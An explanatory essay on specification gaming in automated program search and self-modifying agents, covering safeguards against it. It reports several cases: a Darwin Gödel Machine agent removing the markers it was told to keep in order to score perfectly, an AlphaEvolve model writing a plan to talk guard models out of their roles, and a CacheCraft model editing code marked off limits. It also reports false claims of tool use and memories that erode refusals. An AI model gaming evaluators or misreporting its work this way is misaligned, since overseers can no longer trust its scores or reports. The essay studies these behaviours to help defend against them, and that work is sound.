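*EURISKO*, a 1983 paper by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, is one of the earliest reports. It describes Eurisko, a program that invented its own rules of thumb and worked in areas that included mathematics, circuit design and a war game. Eurisko gave every rule a score between 0 and 1,000, called its Worth, and raised the score when the rule proved useful. Lenat wanted rules that led to good discoveries, and used Worth as a proxy for that.

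Eurisko kept a record of who or what had created each concept. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, these records at first contained only Lenat's name, but more and more of them came to name a rule. One new rule, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat couldn't see what made it so good, so he watched it closely and found that it earned credit by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture.

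This was hard to prevent because the rules could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard that Lenat added. He eventually protected a small part of the program so that the rules could not change it.

H59 looks self-serving, but Eurisko also produced a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be eliminated. That rule was one of the first that Eurisko eliminated, which solved the problem. The same process of altering rules produced both. Whatever process produces them, rules that collect credit, as H59 did, can last because they don't lead to their own removal.

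Lenat also used Eurisko to design fleets for a tournament of the war game Traveller, which it won in 1981 and 1982. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship. Lenat acknowledges that such discoveries had little to do with real naval warfare, but he wanted to win the tournament, so he saw the loophole as a solution. The organisers had wanted something closer to a realistic battle, and they changed the rules to remove the advantages Eurisko had found.

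### Digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of similar stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. The experiments used mostly random mutations and no language model.

In one reported case, researchers used GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by mutating them, to fix a program that sorted lists. The score depended on whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. Reading the program revealed the problem. A check that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have ruled out this program.

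In another experiment, the biologist Charles Ofria wanted to study digital organisms without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his software tested the new organism separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway. Ofria found that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs, which were always the same. He changed the test to use the same variety of inputs as the main environment, but some organisms then evolved to speed up only part of the time, which gave them a chance of passing. In the end he tracked copying rates along whole lines of descent.

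In the third case, researchers used MAP-Elites to find many ways for a six-legged robot to walk, so that it could switch to another if a leg broke. The archive had cells for gaits that differed in how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The researchers expected the cell for no foot contact to stay empty, but the search filled it with a robot that had flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This met the written condition in a way nobody had intended, but the result was useful because it was a real way of walking.

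Eurisko put a quick test for identical items before a slower test for equal ones in Interlisp, the programming language it was written in. The change should hardly have helped, but it made the program faster because a bug in Interlisp slowed the equality test when the items were identical. Interlisp's developers then fixed the bug.

### AlphaEvolve and mathematical checks

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve often exploited loopholes in their evaluators. These loopholes often arose because the code checked a condition only at certain points when it should hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative but the evaluator checks it at only 1,000 points, a function that drops below zero between those points will pass.

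Tolerances caused a similar problem in a question about polygons. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. To find a counterexample, AlphaEvolve had to construct a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Computers usually store distances approximately, so the evaluator at first treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve then put many vertices in almost the same place, which made their distances from any other vertex almost equal.

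Georgiev and colleagues changed the score to divide each vertex's error by the square of the shortest side. Halving that side now quadrupled the weight of each error, so crowding the points together no longer improved the score. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex had three others at the same distance from it, but none in which every vertex had four.

Another problem was to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius so that each touches all the others. Because the search could exploit small numerical errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel, the evaluator required all contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100. AlphaEvolve still found an arrangement of seven cylinders with an error of about 10⁻²³, small enough for mathematicians to try to turn it into a proof. For eight cylinders, it never got the error below 0.003.

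The moving sofa problem asks for the largest shape that can slide around a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the evaluator calculated the largest sofa that could follow it. If the evaluator had checked the sofa only at separate moments, it could have missed the sofa passing through a wall between those moments. In a three-dimensional version, Georgiev and colleagues counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement. This strict method gave a volume of at least 1.81, slightly below their own estimate of 1.84 but above the volumes of the two earlier designs, which were about 1.74 and 1.77.

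A score can also differ from the intended objective even when the evaluator checks solutions correctly. In a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaEvolve had to cover an *n* by *n* grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The prompt asked for a method that worked for every *n*, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for every perfect square, including the 2,025 of the original problem. One such program performed inconsistently on other sizes. Its scored tilings were all valid, but its performance on those other sizes did not affect its score.

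### When the evaluator contains a language model

Georgiev and colleagues also ran two experiments in which the evolved programs could send questions to other language models. In the first, a program had to guess a hidden mathematical function. It gained 1,000 units for each correct guess, and lost 1 unit each time it looked up the function's value at a point and 10 each time it questioned a model that knew the function. That model had instructions to answer only simple questions and never to reveal the function completely.

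AlphaEvolve found ways of asking that made the model state the function in its answer. After that, the best programs differed mainly in how quickly they got it to do so. Georgiev and colleagues then allowed only "yes" or "no" as answers and counted anything else as "yes". This worked better, and the new programs beat programs that could not ask questions. But they used a cheap model, because testing a single program took hundreds of calls, and the model often answered harder questions wrongly.

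The second experiment used a logic puzzle. Three doors hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only about the prize behind the first door. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and each program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors. Opening a door at random wins $70 on average.

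AlphaEvolve found a perfect strategy within minutes, which was to ask a guard what it would say if asked about a door. A lying guard has to lie about its own lie, so it gives the right answer. With ideal guards this strategy wins $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the models playing the guards gave confused answers. AlphaEvolve's language model identified this problem in its working text, and clearer wording raised the average to $94.

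The next proposal in the working text was to attack the simulation instead of following the puzzle's rules. Later programs tried to talk the guards out of their roles, and the average rose in steps to $110. The final program tells a guard to be truthful, then asks where the money is. It gets a perfect score but has not solved the puzzle, because a guard who really always lied would give the wrong answer.

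### CacheCraft

A small change to one line of code can create an exploit. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CacheCraft, which uses OpenEvolve to search for ways to save memory when a language model reads a long text. The model stores information about every token in a cache, and CacheCraft looks for a policy that discards most of this information while keeping what the model needs to answer questions. The score is the model's accuracy on tests that require finding information in long texts.

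In one set of four runs, the best policies from two of them scored 95.6 when they were supposed to discard 88% of the cache. This was suspiciously good, because the model scored 95.7 with its full cache. Poudel and colleagues checked which tokens the two policies kept and found that both kept all of them. The original code sorted the tokens and returned only the most important ones. The language model had rewritten that line without its last few characters, so the code returned the whole list. The evaluator measured accuracy without checking how many tokens were left.

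Poudel and colleagues added a check on the number of tokens and restored the missing characters. The two policies then scored 68.2 and 27.0, well below the 84.6 scored by the best policy from their other searches. The evaluator now treats a policy that keeps the wrong number of tokens as invalid instead of giving it a low score.

The same change appeared in a longer run of 1,500 rounds. By round 1,073, that run had found a policy that scored 90.7 without cheating, while discarding the required 83% of the cache. In round 1,264, a policy that kept the whole cache became the best program with a false score of 95.6, and the search did not retain the earlier policy.

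This time the language model changed code that comments marked as off limits. But OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't explain these markers, and the software that applied the model's edits didn't enforce them.

### The AI CUDA Engineer and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. It used language models and evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics processors. Programs that gave correct results were scored on their speed. Sakana reported that many operations ran 10 to 100 times faster, but people outside the company tested some of the programs and found that the gains were not real. Sakana then explained in an update that the search had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check, as well as other exploits in the tasks. The company strengthened the evaluator and said it would revise its results.

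*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The system keeps new versions of the agent and scores them on programming tasks. The researchers noticed that the agent sometimes claimed to have used tools, such as software tests, when it had not. They asked it to reduce these false claims and scored it with code that looked for certain markers in the agent's records. Some versions made real improvements, but one got a perfect score by removing the markers, which it had been instructed to leave alone. The researchers discovered this by reading the changes to the agent's code, which the system saves for every version.

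### Accident or intent

Ofria's organisms mutated at random, and selection kept those that happened to pass the test, so they behaved as though they were hiding their speed from it. A language model generating the candidates could plan such an exploit, but the exploit alone wouldn't show that it had.

CacheCraft's exploit was probably an accident, though the evidence does not rule out intent. Leaving a few characters off the end of a line is an ordinary programming mistake, and even a low rate would explain the results. If each of 500 rounds had about a 1 in 700 chance of producing it, half of all runs would contain it, which matches the two out of four that did. During the long run, the language model had also rewritten another part of the code marked as off limits, cutting a list of 22 data fields to 5. Such edits suggest that it generally ignored the markers, which would make sense if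 nobody had told it about them. The model wrote out no reasoning in that run, so there is no stated plan to examine.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine case, the agent's language model removed the markers even though its instructions mentioned them, so missing information can't explain the removal as it could in the CacheCraft case. This doesn't show that the model removed the markers to raise the score. It may have failed to follow the instruction while trying to do the task in another way. Sakana's account of the AI CUDA Engineer describes what the programs did and also leaves the question of intent open.

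In AlphaEvolve's geometry problems, the exploit may have come from a search program rather than the language model. Most of these searches used search mode, in which the language model writes programs that search for solutions. If such a program adjusts a polygon's corners to improve the score, it can push them together and exploit a flaw in the evaluator, even if the language model did not write it to do so.

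The logic puzzle provides the best evidence of intent. The model's text described the obstacle, set out a plan to attack the simulation and contrasted this with playing by the rules. Later programs carried out the plan. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its output, but a plan written before the act is much better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. This case is therefore difficult to describe as an accident that selection happened to keep.

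Selection still mattered, because the first attempts at manipulation won only a little more than honest questions did, and it took several versions to reach $110. The model had also left comments in its programs about the guards' weaknesses. Since AlphaEvolve puts earlier programs in its prompts, such comments could pass from one round to the next. The plan could then persist across calls to the model, even if the model remembered nothing between them.

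This is evidence that a generator can aim for a high score in a way its users did not intend, at least within a single proposal. It doesn't show that the model had a lasting wish to cheat. The goal of the puzzle was to win as much as possible, and Georgiev and colleagues don't report any instruction against manipulating the guards. The model may have treated manipulating them as a legitimate way to do the task, as Lenat treated the loopholes in Traveller.

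Researchers could separate accident from intent more clearly by giving a generator the same program many times, with and without information about how the evaluator works, and counting the exploits before any selection. If CacheCraft's model dropped the end of the line equally often in both conditions, the change would look like an ordinary mistake. If it did so mainly when its prompt showed that the evaluator ignored the number of tokens, that would suggest it was exploiting the flaw on purpose. This experiment is close to the causal test of Kenton and colleagues.

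### How often exploits occur

These cases show that exploits happen with both random mutation and language models, in systems built decades apart. In many of them, the evaluator leaves out a condition that its designers took for granted, such as that a sorted list should still contain its original numbers. The cases do not show how common exploits are, because they are not a random sample.

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, so a search that worked as expected would not have qualified. Other exploits may be missing because researchers fixed the evaluator without reporting them. Lenat reviewed Eurisko's results after about every 12 hours of computing time and removed rules he thought invalid or undesirable, so the paper describes only some of what the program produced. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the tournament victory.

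Georgiev and colleagues avoid part of this problem by aiming to report every mathematical problem they tried, including failures. That makes their 67 problems a better sample than a collection of anecdotes. However, they don't count how many problems had exploits or how many runs found one. They also designed some evaluators to prevent exploits from the start.

CacheCraft recorded exploits in two of its four runs, but four runs are too few to give a reliable rate, even for that system. The count also depends on what the researchers could notice, and counting only suspicious scores misses the exploits that look most like real improvements. The researchers noticed the policies that kept every token because they scored almost exactly the same as the full cache. A policy that kept 20% of the tokens instead of the required 12% might have scored only a few points too high and could have passed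 for a good result. Sakana published its exploits as successes, and outsiders had to run the programs to find them.

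## Program search in use, and loops run by agents

Since at least the spring of 2024, Google's data centres have run a program found by AlphaEvolve. Using a program in practice can provide evidence that experiments can't, because a program that only scores well on its evaluator should perform poorly on real work. However, most of the figures come from Google, and outsiders can't rerun a search that depends on its private systems.

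### AlphaEvolve at Google

The best-documented case is job scheduling. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are still free, and those processors then sit idle. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve search for a function that ranks the available machines for each new job. It found this one:

$$\text{priority} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here *c* is the share of a machine's free processing capacity that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The fractions *c*/*m* and *m*/*c* add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they differ, so the function favours machines where the job would take similar shares of both resources. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free gets a priority of −2.5. One with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free gets −5.8, because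 the job would take half of its free processors but only a tenth of its free memory.

Google tested the function on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it in all its data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average, and that measurements in the real data centres confirmed the simulator's results. This is good evidence that the function did not just exploit the simulator. The design also limited the possible damage, because the function only ranks machines that can already run the job.

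AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit for one of Google's AI chips by removing unnecessary bits, and Google adopted the change. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that standard design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage, so the change may have made no difference to the finished chip.

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues published a longer list of uses. They report that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's chips, and that in two days it found better rules for managing a cache, which had previously taken people months. It also raised the share of cases in which a neural network for electricity grids found workable solutions from 14% to over 88%. The payments company Klarna, an outside customer, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

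The 2026 account mentions no failures and doesn't give the number of projects Google tried. The reported results could be typical or the best of several hundred, and the optimiser's curse applies to a list of successes as much as to a list of candidates. Some of the percentages are also hard to interpret. For example, FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4% and saved over 15,000 kilometres a year. If both figures describe the same routes, those routes total about 145,000 kilometres a year, or 400 a day, which is probably a small part of the company's operations.

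Customers supply working code and choose the measures AlphaEvolve should improve, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*. How well the score matches the intended objective therefore depends on each customer's evaluator, as well as on Google's engineers.

### The 67 mathematical problems

The evidence from mathematics is more complete because it includes failures. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried. It matched the best known result for 36 and fell short on 8. Some of the known results are already optimal, so AlphaEvolve could at best match them.

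Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, told Quanta that an expert in the right field might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. The team got comparable results in a day or two per problem, often without being experts. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions already within reach of current mathematics, but is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new idea.

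They also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. Part of the skill is designing the score. In the touching cylinders problem, for example, a score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster than a simple count of how many touch, which gives no credit for a near miss.

Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how experts work with AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. These experts ran their own slower search around the program search by studying the results, changing the evaluator and starting again. A count of AlphaEvolve's model calls leaves out whatever optimisation they contributed.

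People can also find value in a search result beyond what its score measures. In October 2025, mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to search for large values of the d-invariant, which measures the complexity of certain structures that connect different orderings of a set of items. They noticed that the program AlphaEvolve wrote became much shorter when the number of items was a power of 2. They worked out why and found high-dimensional cubes that nobody had expected.

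### Search that speeds up its own model's training

Google has also used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini, the language model that AlphaEvolve runs on. Training involves many matrix multiplications, whose speed depends on how the software divides each matrix into smaller blocks. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that chooses the block sizes, scoring each candidate by its running time on Google's chips. The search used half of the matrix shapes Google had collected from real use, and the engineers kept the other half for testing.

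Novikov and colleagues report that the new rule made the multiplication code 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. They write in the white paper that the search took days instead of several months of engineering, but in their announcement the same week they gave the engineering time as "weeks".

The two percentages imply that this code accounted for about 5% of training time. Making the code 23% faster cuts its running time by 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19%, and 19% of 5% is roughly 1%. Even if AlphaEvolve cut the code's running time to zero, training time would fall by only about 5%.

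Feedback arises if faster training leads to a better model, which then finds further savings. Suppose each saving leads to another that is *r* times as large. For small savings, the total is about

$$1\% \times (1 + r + r^2 + \cdots) = \frac{1\%}{1-r}$$

as long as *r* is less than 1. With *r* = 0.1 the total is 1.1%, and with *r* = 0.5 it is 2%. The savings keep adding up without levelling off only if *r* is at least 1.

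Novikov and colleagues measured the 1% but not *r*, which is probably very small for this saving alone, because a 100-day training run would finish only a day sooner. If Google trained Gemini for that extra day, the model would hardly get better at writing programs. The feedback is real, but its measured effect is a modest saving in training time. It could become more important if search found many such savings or a much better way to train.

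This kind of feedback changes how fast Gemini trains but doesn't teach it to pursue AlphaEvolve's scores. Other systems do train on such scores, including EvoTune and TTT-Discover, the latter described by Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) in *AVO*.

### A coding agent as the generator

In AlphaEvolve, fixed code chooses the earlier programs, calls the language model and sends its answer to the evaluator. AVO, a system from Chen and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA, instead gives these jobs to a coding agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

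The main task was to speed up attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each token in a text to the others. NVIDIA's engineers and the developers of FlashAttention-4, an open-source alternative, had already spent months optimising attention for the same chip.

The agent starts with a working program, the evaluator and reference material that includes the source code of FlashAttention-4. It checks where earlier versions are slow, reads about the relevant part of the chip, and edits the code. Then it runs the evaluator, which scores the code zero if its output is wrong and otherwise measures its speed. If the result is disappointing, the agent tries to work out why and edits the code again. The system saves a new version only if it is correct and at least as fast as the best so far. A separate monitor detects when the agent is stuck and suggests other directions.

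For example, version 19 checked at every step whether a running total needed rescaling, and calculated a scaling factor only if it did. The check took more time than it saved because it made parallel parts of the program wait for one another. In version 20, the agent removed the check and always calculated the factor, using 1 when no change was needed. This made one form of attention 8.1% faster.

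Over seven days, the agent explored more than 500 possible improvements and saved 40 versions. The final program was up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's software and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, although on some shorter inputs the differences were too small to measure reliably. Chen and colleagues also tested the program in 80 configurations, most of which were not used in the search. It beat FlashAttention-4 in 74 of them and was 3% faster on average. This is good evidence against overfitting, but the test checked correctness and measured speed with the same procedures as the search, so it could have missed a flaw in those procedures.

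On three other tasks, AVO's programs were about 31% faster than those of K-Search, the best of three evolutionary systems in the comparison. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent. They gave AVO and K-Search the same running time, but not necessarily the same number of tokens. They also don't name the language models the other systems used, so a stronger model could explain part of AVO's advantage.

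The agent also depended on the rest of the system. When Chen and colleagues removed the monitoring mechanism, the best program for one task took 34.6 microseconds instead of 18.4. Without the reference library, it took 18.8. They report only one figure for each condition, so chance may account for some of the difference. Without monitoring, the agent could get stuck switching between fast but incorrect programs and correct but slow ones. Eight agents that shared programs every four hours produced programs that took 4% to 13% less time than the best from eight agents working separately.

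### Goal-directedness inside the loop

When the generator is an agent, that part of the loop can itself pursue the score. Unlike AlphaEvolve's model, AVO's agent can test an idea, see a low score and change its plan before it submits anything. Most of the 500 ideas never became saved versions, so much of the selection happened inside the generator.

The accounts of goal-directedness apply more clearly to this agent than to a model that writes one program at a time. The agent tries options and rejects those that do badly on a stated objective, which comes close to the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues require. It would probably do well on the causal test too. If the evaluator rewarded low memory use instead of speed, the agent would see the new scores and could start saving memory in the same session. Nobody has reported this experiment for AVO, but it would be easy to run.

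Even a positive result would only show that the agent pursues the score during the task. The same agent does ordinary software engineering when given other instructions, so it may stop pursuing fast attention programs once the task ends.

It is also harder to find out how such a loop searches. Anyone can read FunSearch's rule for choosing parents, but *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) points out that when an agent runs the search, control is implicit in the agent's behaviour. *Organon* (2026) describes a system that starts with ordinary rules, which favour high-scoring parents and keep the best candidates. Its agent can revise these rules, the instructions it gives to other agents, and the internal procedure for evaluating their work. Unlike a fixed rule, Organon's selection rule can therefore adapt, as the causal test requires.

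An agent that can run its evaluator may also investigate how the evaluator works, even without evolutionary search. In July 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation scored them.

### Agents that change themselves

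Some agents also carry what they learn from one task to the next, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does when it rewrites its own code. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether such changes make agents less safe. They looked for this harmful drift, which they call misevolution, in agents' workflows, memories, model weights and tools.

The workflow experiment is the closest to program search. A workflow is a program that specifies how an agent calls its language model. A system called AFlow used tree search to improve a workflow over 20 rounds, scoring each version on ordinary programming problems. Shao and colleagues then asked the original and improved workflows to write harmful code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% with the original to 5.6% with the improved version.

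The new workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers independently, then combined them in a step that tended to choose the most detailed. This may explain why refusals almost disappeared. If each answer has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the workflow refuses only when all three do, it will refuse 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time, which is close to the observed 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, since a model that refuses a request once is more likely to refuse it again. No part of the system had to aim at causing harm for refusals to fall. The score rewarded correct programs, and none of the test problems called for a refusal.

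Memory also had a large effect. An agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its notes in the prompt, it refused 54.4%, though its weights had not changed. Telling the agent to treat the notes only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. Any long passage about programming might have made the agent less likely to refuse, so the experiment doesn't show that what it had learned caused the drop. A comparison with unrelated notes of the same length would help settle this.

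Another experiment followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how agents save interactions that got good feedback and retrieve them in similar cases. This memory works much like the store in a search loop. The customer's rating acts as the evaluator, but it doesn't measure what the refund costs the company.

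Shao and colleagues also gave leading models 40 invented cases in which past records linked a bad action to high ratings. Several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the bad action more than 60% of the time, while none did so without the records. Because the researchers wrote the misleading records, the test measures how easily such records can influence an agent, not how often an agent would acquire them.

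Training on self-generated data made every model tested less safe. Agents also created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, and even the best model rejected only 7.3% of outside software that contained hidden malicious code. These tool failures are worrying, but they are weaker evidence of drift because there was no earlier, safer version of the agents for comparison.

Later work has examined how such changes become permanent. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes agents that succeed at a task in an unsafe way and save the method as a reusable skill. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) finds that severe losses of ability tend to occur in a few of an agent's possible lines of development, so the average can improve while some lines get much worse. It also finds that tests used to decide whether to accept a change agreed with later results only about 56% of the time, compared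 with 50% for a coin toss. Stricter acceptance rules cut the share of harmful changes from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%.

### Missing search logs

Measurements after deployment can reveal an exploit that survived until release, but not how many exploits engineers removed during the search.

Counting those exploits requires a log of every candidate, its score and the version of the evaluator that scored it. EvoTrace provides much of this for research runs. Novikov and colleagues describe the successful programs for Google's infrastructure but do not report the number of runs or the candidates that failed.

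Many failed projects probably go unreported as well. The mathematician Terence Tao, who worked on the 67 problems, told Quanta that current AI models achieve "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

Logs would be even more useful when an agent runs the search. Chen and colleagues show the progress of AVO's 40 saved versions, but not the full search between them. The agent's abandoned attempts are the most likely place to find evidence of what it was pursuing. A researcher could check whether it ever considered fooling the timer or the correctness test, and what it did next.

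## How well safeguards on search work

Search logs help people find exploits after they happen. Safeguards are meant to make exploits rarer or stop the search from selecting them, by weakening selection, limiting what the search can write or improving the evaluator. Most also make some good solutions harder to reach.

### Quantilisers

A search that always keeps the highest-scoring candidate is the most exposed to errors in the score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents the quantiliser, a less extreme rule from Jessica Taylor. The announcement gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

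A quantiliser draws candidates from a base distribution, a source that people already trust. In program search, this could be the generator run without feedback. The quantiliser ranks the candidates by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 1% and 10,000 samples, it picks one of the best 100.

This limits the harm from anything the score leaves out. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the base distribution produces candidate *x*, and let *c*(*x*) be its hidden cost, which is never negative. The quantiliser spreads all of its probability over a fraction *q* of the base distribution, so it picks *x* with a probability *Q*(*x*) of at most *P*(*x*)/*q*. Therefore

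$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_x Q(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_x P(x)\,c(x) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_P[c]$$

With *q* = 1%, the expected cost can rise at most a hundredfold. This bound still holds when candidates tie at the cut-off, if the rule shares the remaining probability among them in proportion to *P*, as in the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

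In the earlier example, where one candidate in 10,000 was a worthless exploit, a search that kept the best of 100,000 candidates almost always returned an exploit. A quantiliser with *q* = 1% returns one only 1% of the time, and its choices are worth about 1.87 on average, compared with about 2.07 for the best of 1,000. With *q* = 0.1%, a tenth of its choices are exploits, but the average value rises to about 2.16. With *q* = 0.01%, every choice is an exploit. The best *q* therefore depends on the exploit rate, which people usually don't know.

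The bound is also useful only if the base distribution is safe enough. If the generator wrote exploits 5% of the time, a bound that permits a hundredfold increase would allow every choice to be an exploit. It also covers only a single selection from a fixed distribution. In an evolutionary loop, each selection changes what the model writes next, so two successive rounds of 1% selection could raise the expected harm ten thousandfold.

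*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a related rule for an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays in it. On average it loses little if only a small fraction of states are corrupt. For example, if 1,000 states pass the threshold and 10 of those pass by error, the agent has a 1% chance of ending up in a corrupt state.

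Neither rule would have worked on the stored programs from the worst transaction-scheduling run, because the exploit had become common among the high-scoring programs. A quantiliser would have to sample from the generator before selection changed the generator's prompts.

A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 1% of candidates tends to miss rare successes. It adds only 6.6 bits of optimisation beyond the base distribution, however many candidates the system draws. Few FunSearch runs found the 512-point cap set, so a random pick from the top 1% of programs would probably have missed it. Training a model to behave like a quantiliser is also an open problem, according to a contributor to a discussion at Forethought. Program search can avoid that problem by sampling programs and ranking them.

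### Stopping early and regularised selection

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it makes no candidate more than *n* times as likely as it would be in a single draw. Keeping the best of 100 samples can therefore raise the expected cost at most a hundredfold, the same limit as for a 1% quantiliser. Limiting the number of samples is the simplest way to weaken selection, and it can sacrifice little of the true reward. On the illustrative version of Gao and colleagues' curve, where the true reward peaks at about 1,400 samples, stopping at 100 gives 94% of the peak.

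Knowing when to stop a search is difficult because it requires a measure of true value other than the score. Stopping early would have saved the honest policy that CacheCraft's long run lost in round 1,264, but it can't help when an exploit appears early, as in AdaEvolve, which reached its transaction-scheduling exploit within 40 rounds.

Regularised forms of best-of-n keep drawing samples and instead weaken the preference for high scores in the final choice. One approach picks at random but favours higher scores, using the same softmax formula as FunSearch's rule for choosing parents. This works poorly against exploits with enormous scores. The transaction-scheduling exploit scored 21,277 and the next best program 4,973. Even at a temperature of 1,000, the formula makes the exploit about 12 million times as likely to be chosen as that program. A quantiliser avoids this problem because it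 uses only the ranking of the samples.

Another approach subtracts a penalty from the scores of candidates that the generator was unlikely to write. This should help when exploits are unusual programs, but an exploit that consists of a forgotten line or a few missing characters is not very unusual. The penalty also lowers the scores of discoveries, which are unlikely programs too. Most of the evidence on how much selection is too much comes from language models answering questions, so it is uncertain how well these methods work for program search.

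### Limiting what the search can write

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied three open-source search systems to ten problems in computer systems. One problem was to spread the work of a large language model across many chips. Part of the model is divided into sub-networks called experts, and each candidate program decides how many copies of each expert to make and where to put them. One candidate achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Cheng and colleagues then required at least one copy of every expert.

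They also observed that exploits became more frequent and harder to spot when the language model could rewrite a whole file instead of making limited edits. In the PRISM task, a rewritten program deleted the variable that set the memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on. Restricting edits could have prevented this by keeping the variable outside the part of the file the model may change. In Cloudcast, another rewritten program left out some of the data it was supposed to send, which cut its apparent cost by 90%.

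These examples make a good case for limited edits, but they don't measure how much safer such edits are. Cheng and colleagues compare a limit on the number of changed lines to the penalties that keep a model close to its original behaviour during training. But a small edit can change a program's behaviour completely, which weakens the comparison. CacheCraft's exploit needed only a few missing characters. A limit on edits also doesn't prevent an exploit inside the part the model is free to change.

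Limiting edits reduces the variety of programs the search produces. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with limited edits and allowing whole-file rewrites when the search needs programs with a different structure. But a narrower task can also help the search. When the Cloudcast prompt included the simulator's internal details, the model wasted rounds adjusting them. The search was more effective when the prompt included only the function to improve and a few helper functions.

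A stricter method lets the model edit anything but replaces the most important parts just before the evaluation. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, used it for a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The trained model must reach a loss of 3.28, a measure of how badly it predicts text. When a program runs, the evaluator replaces its training data, test data, test length and loss function with the evaluator's own. The program therefore can't reach the target by making the test easier or redefining the loss.

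The search still cut the record training time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds after about 900 programs. But it could not have discovered a better loss function, a limitation that Jin and colleagues accept as necessary. Measuring how many exploits the method prevents would require a comparison with a search that doesn't use it.

Run-time insertion also does not correct a poorly chosen score. The contest required a final loss of 3.28 or lower, but the search ranked programs by the average time per training step multiplied by the final loss, with the lowest result ranked first. A program that ended with a loss of 4 would therefore rank above one that just reached 3.28 if its steps took half as long. The researchers had to apply the contest's requirement separately.

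### Attacking the evaluator in advance

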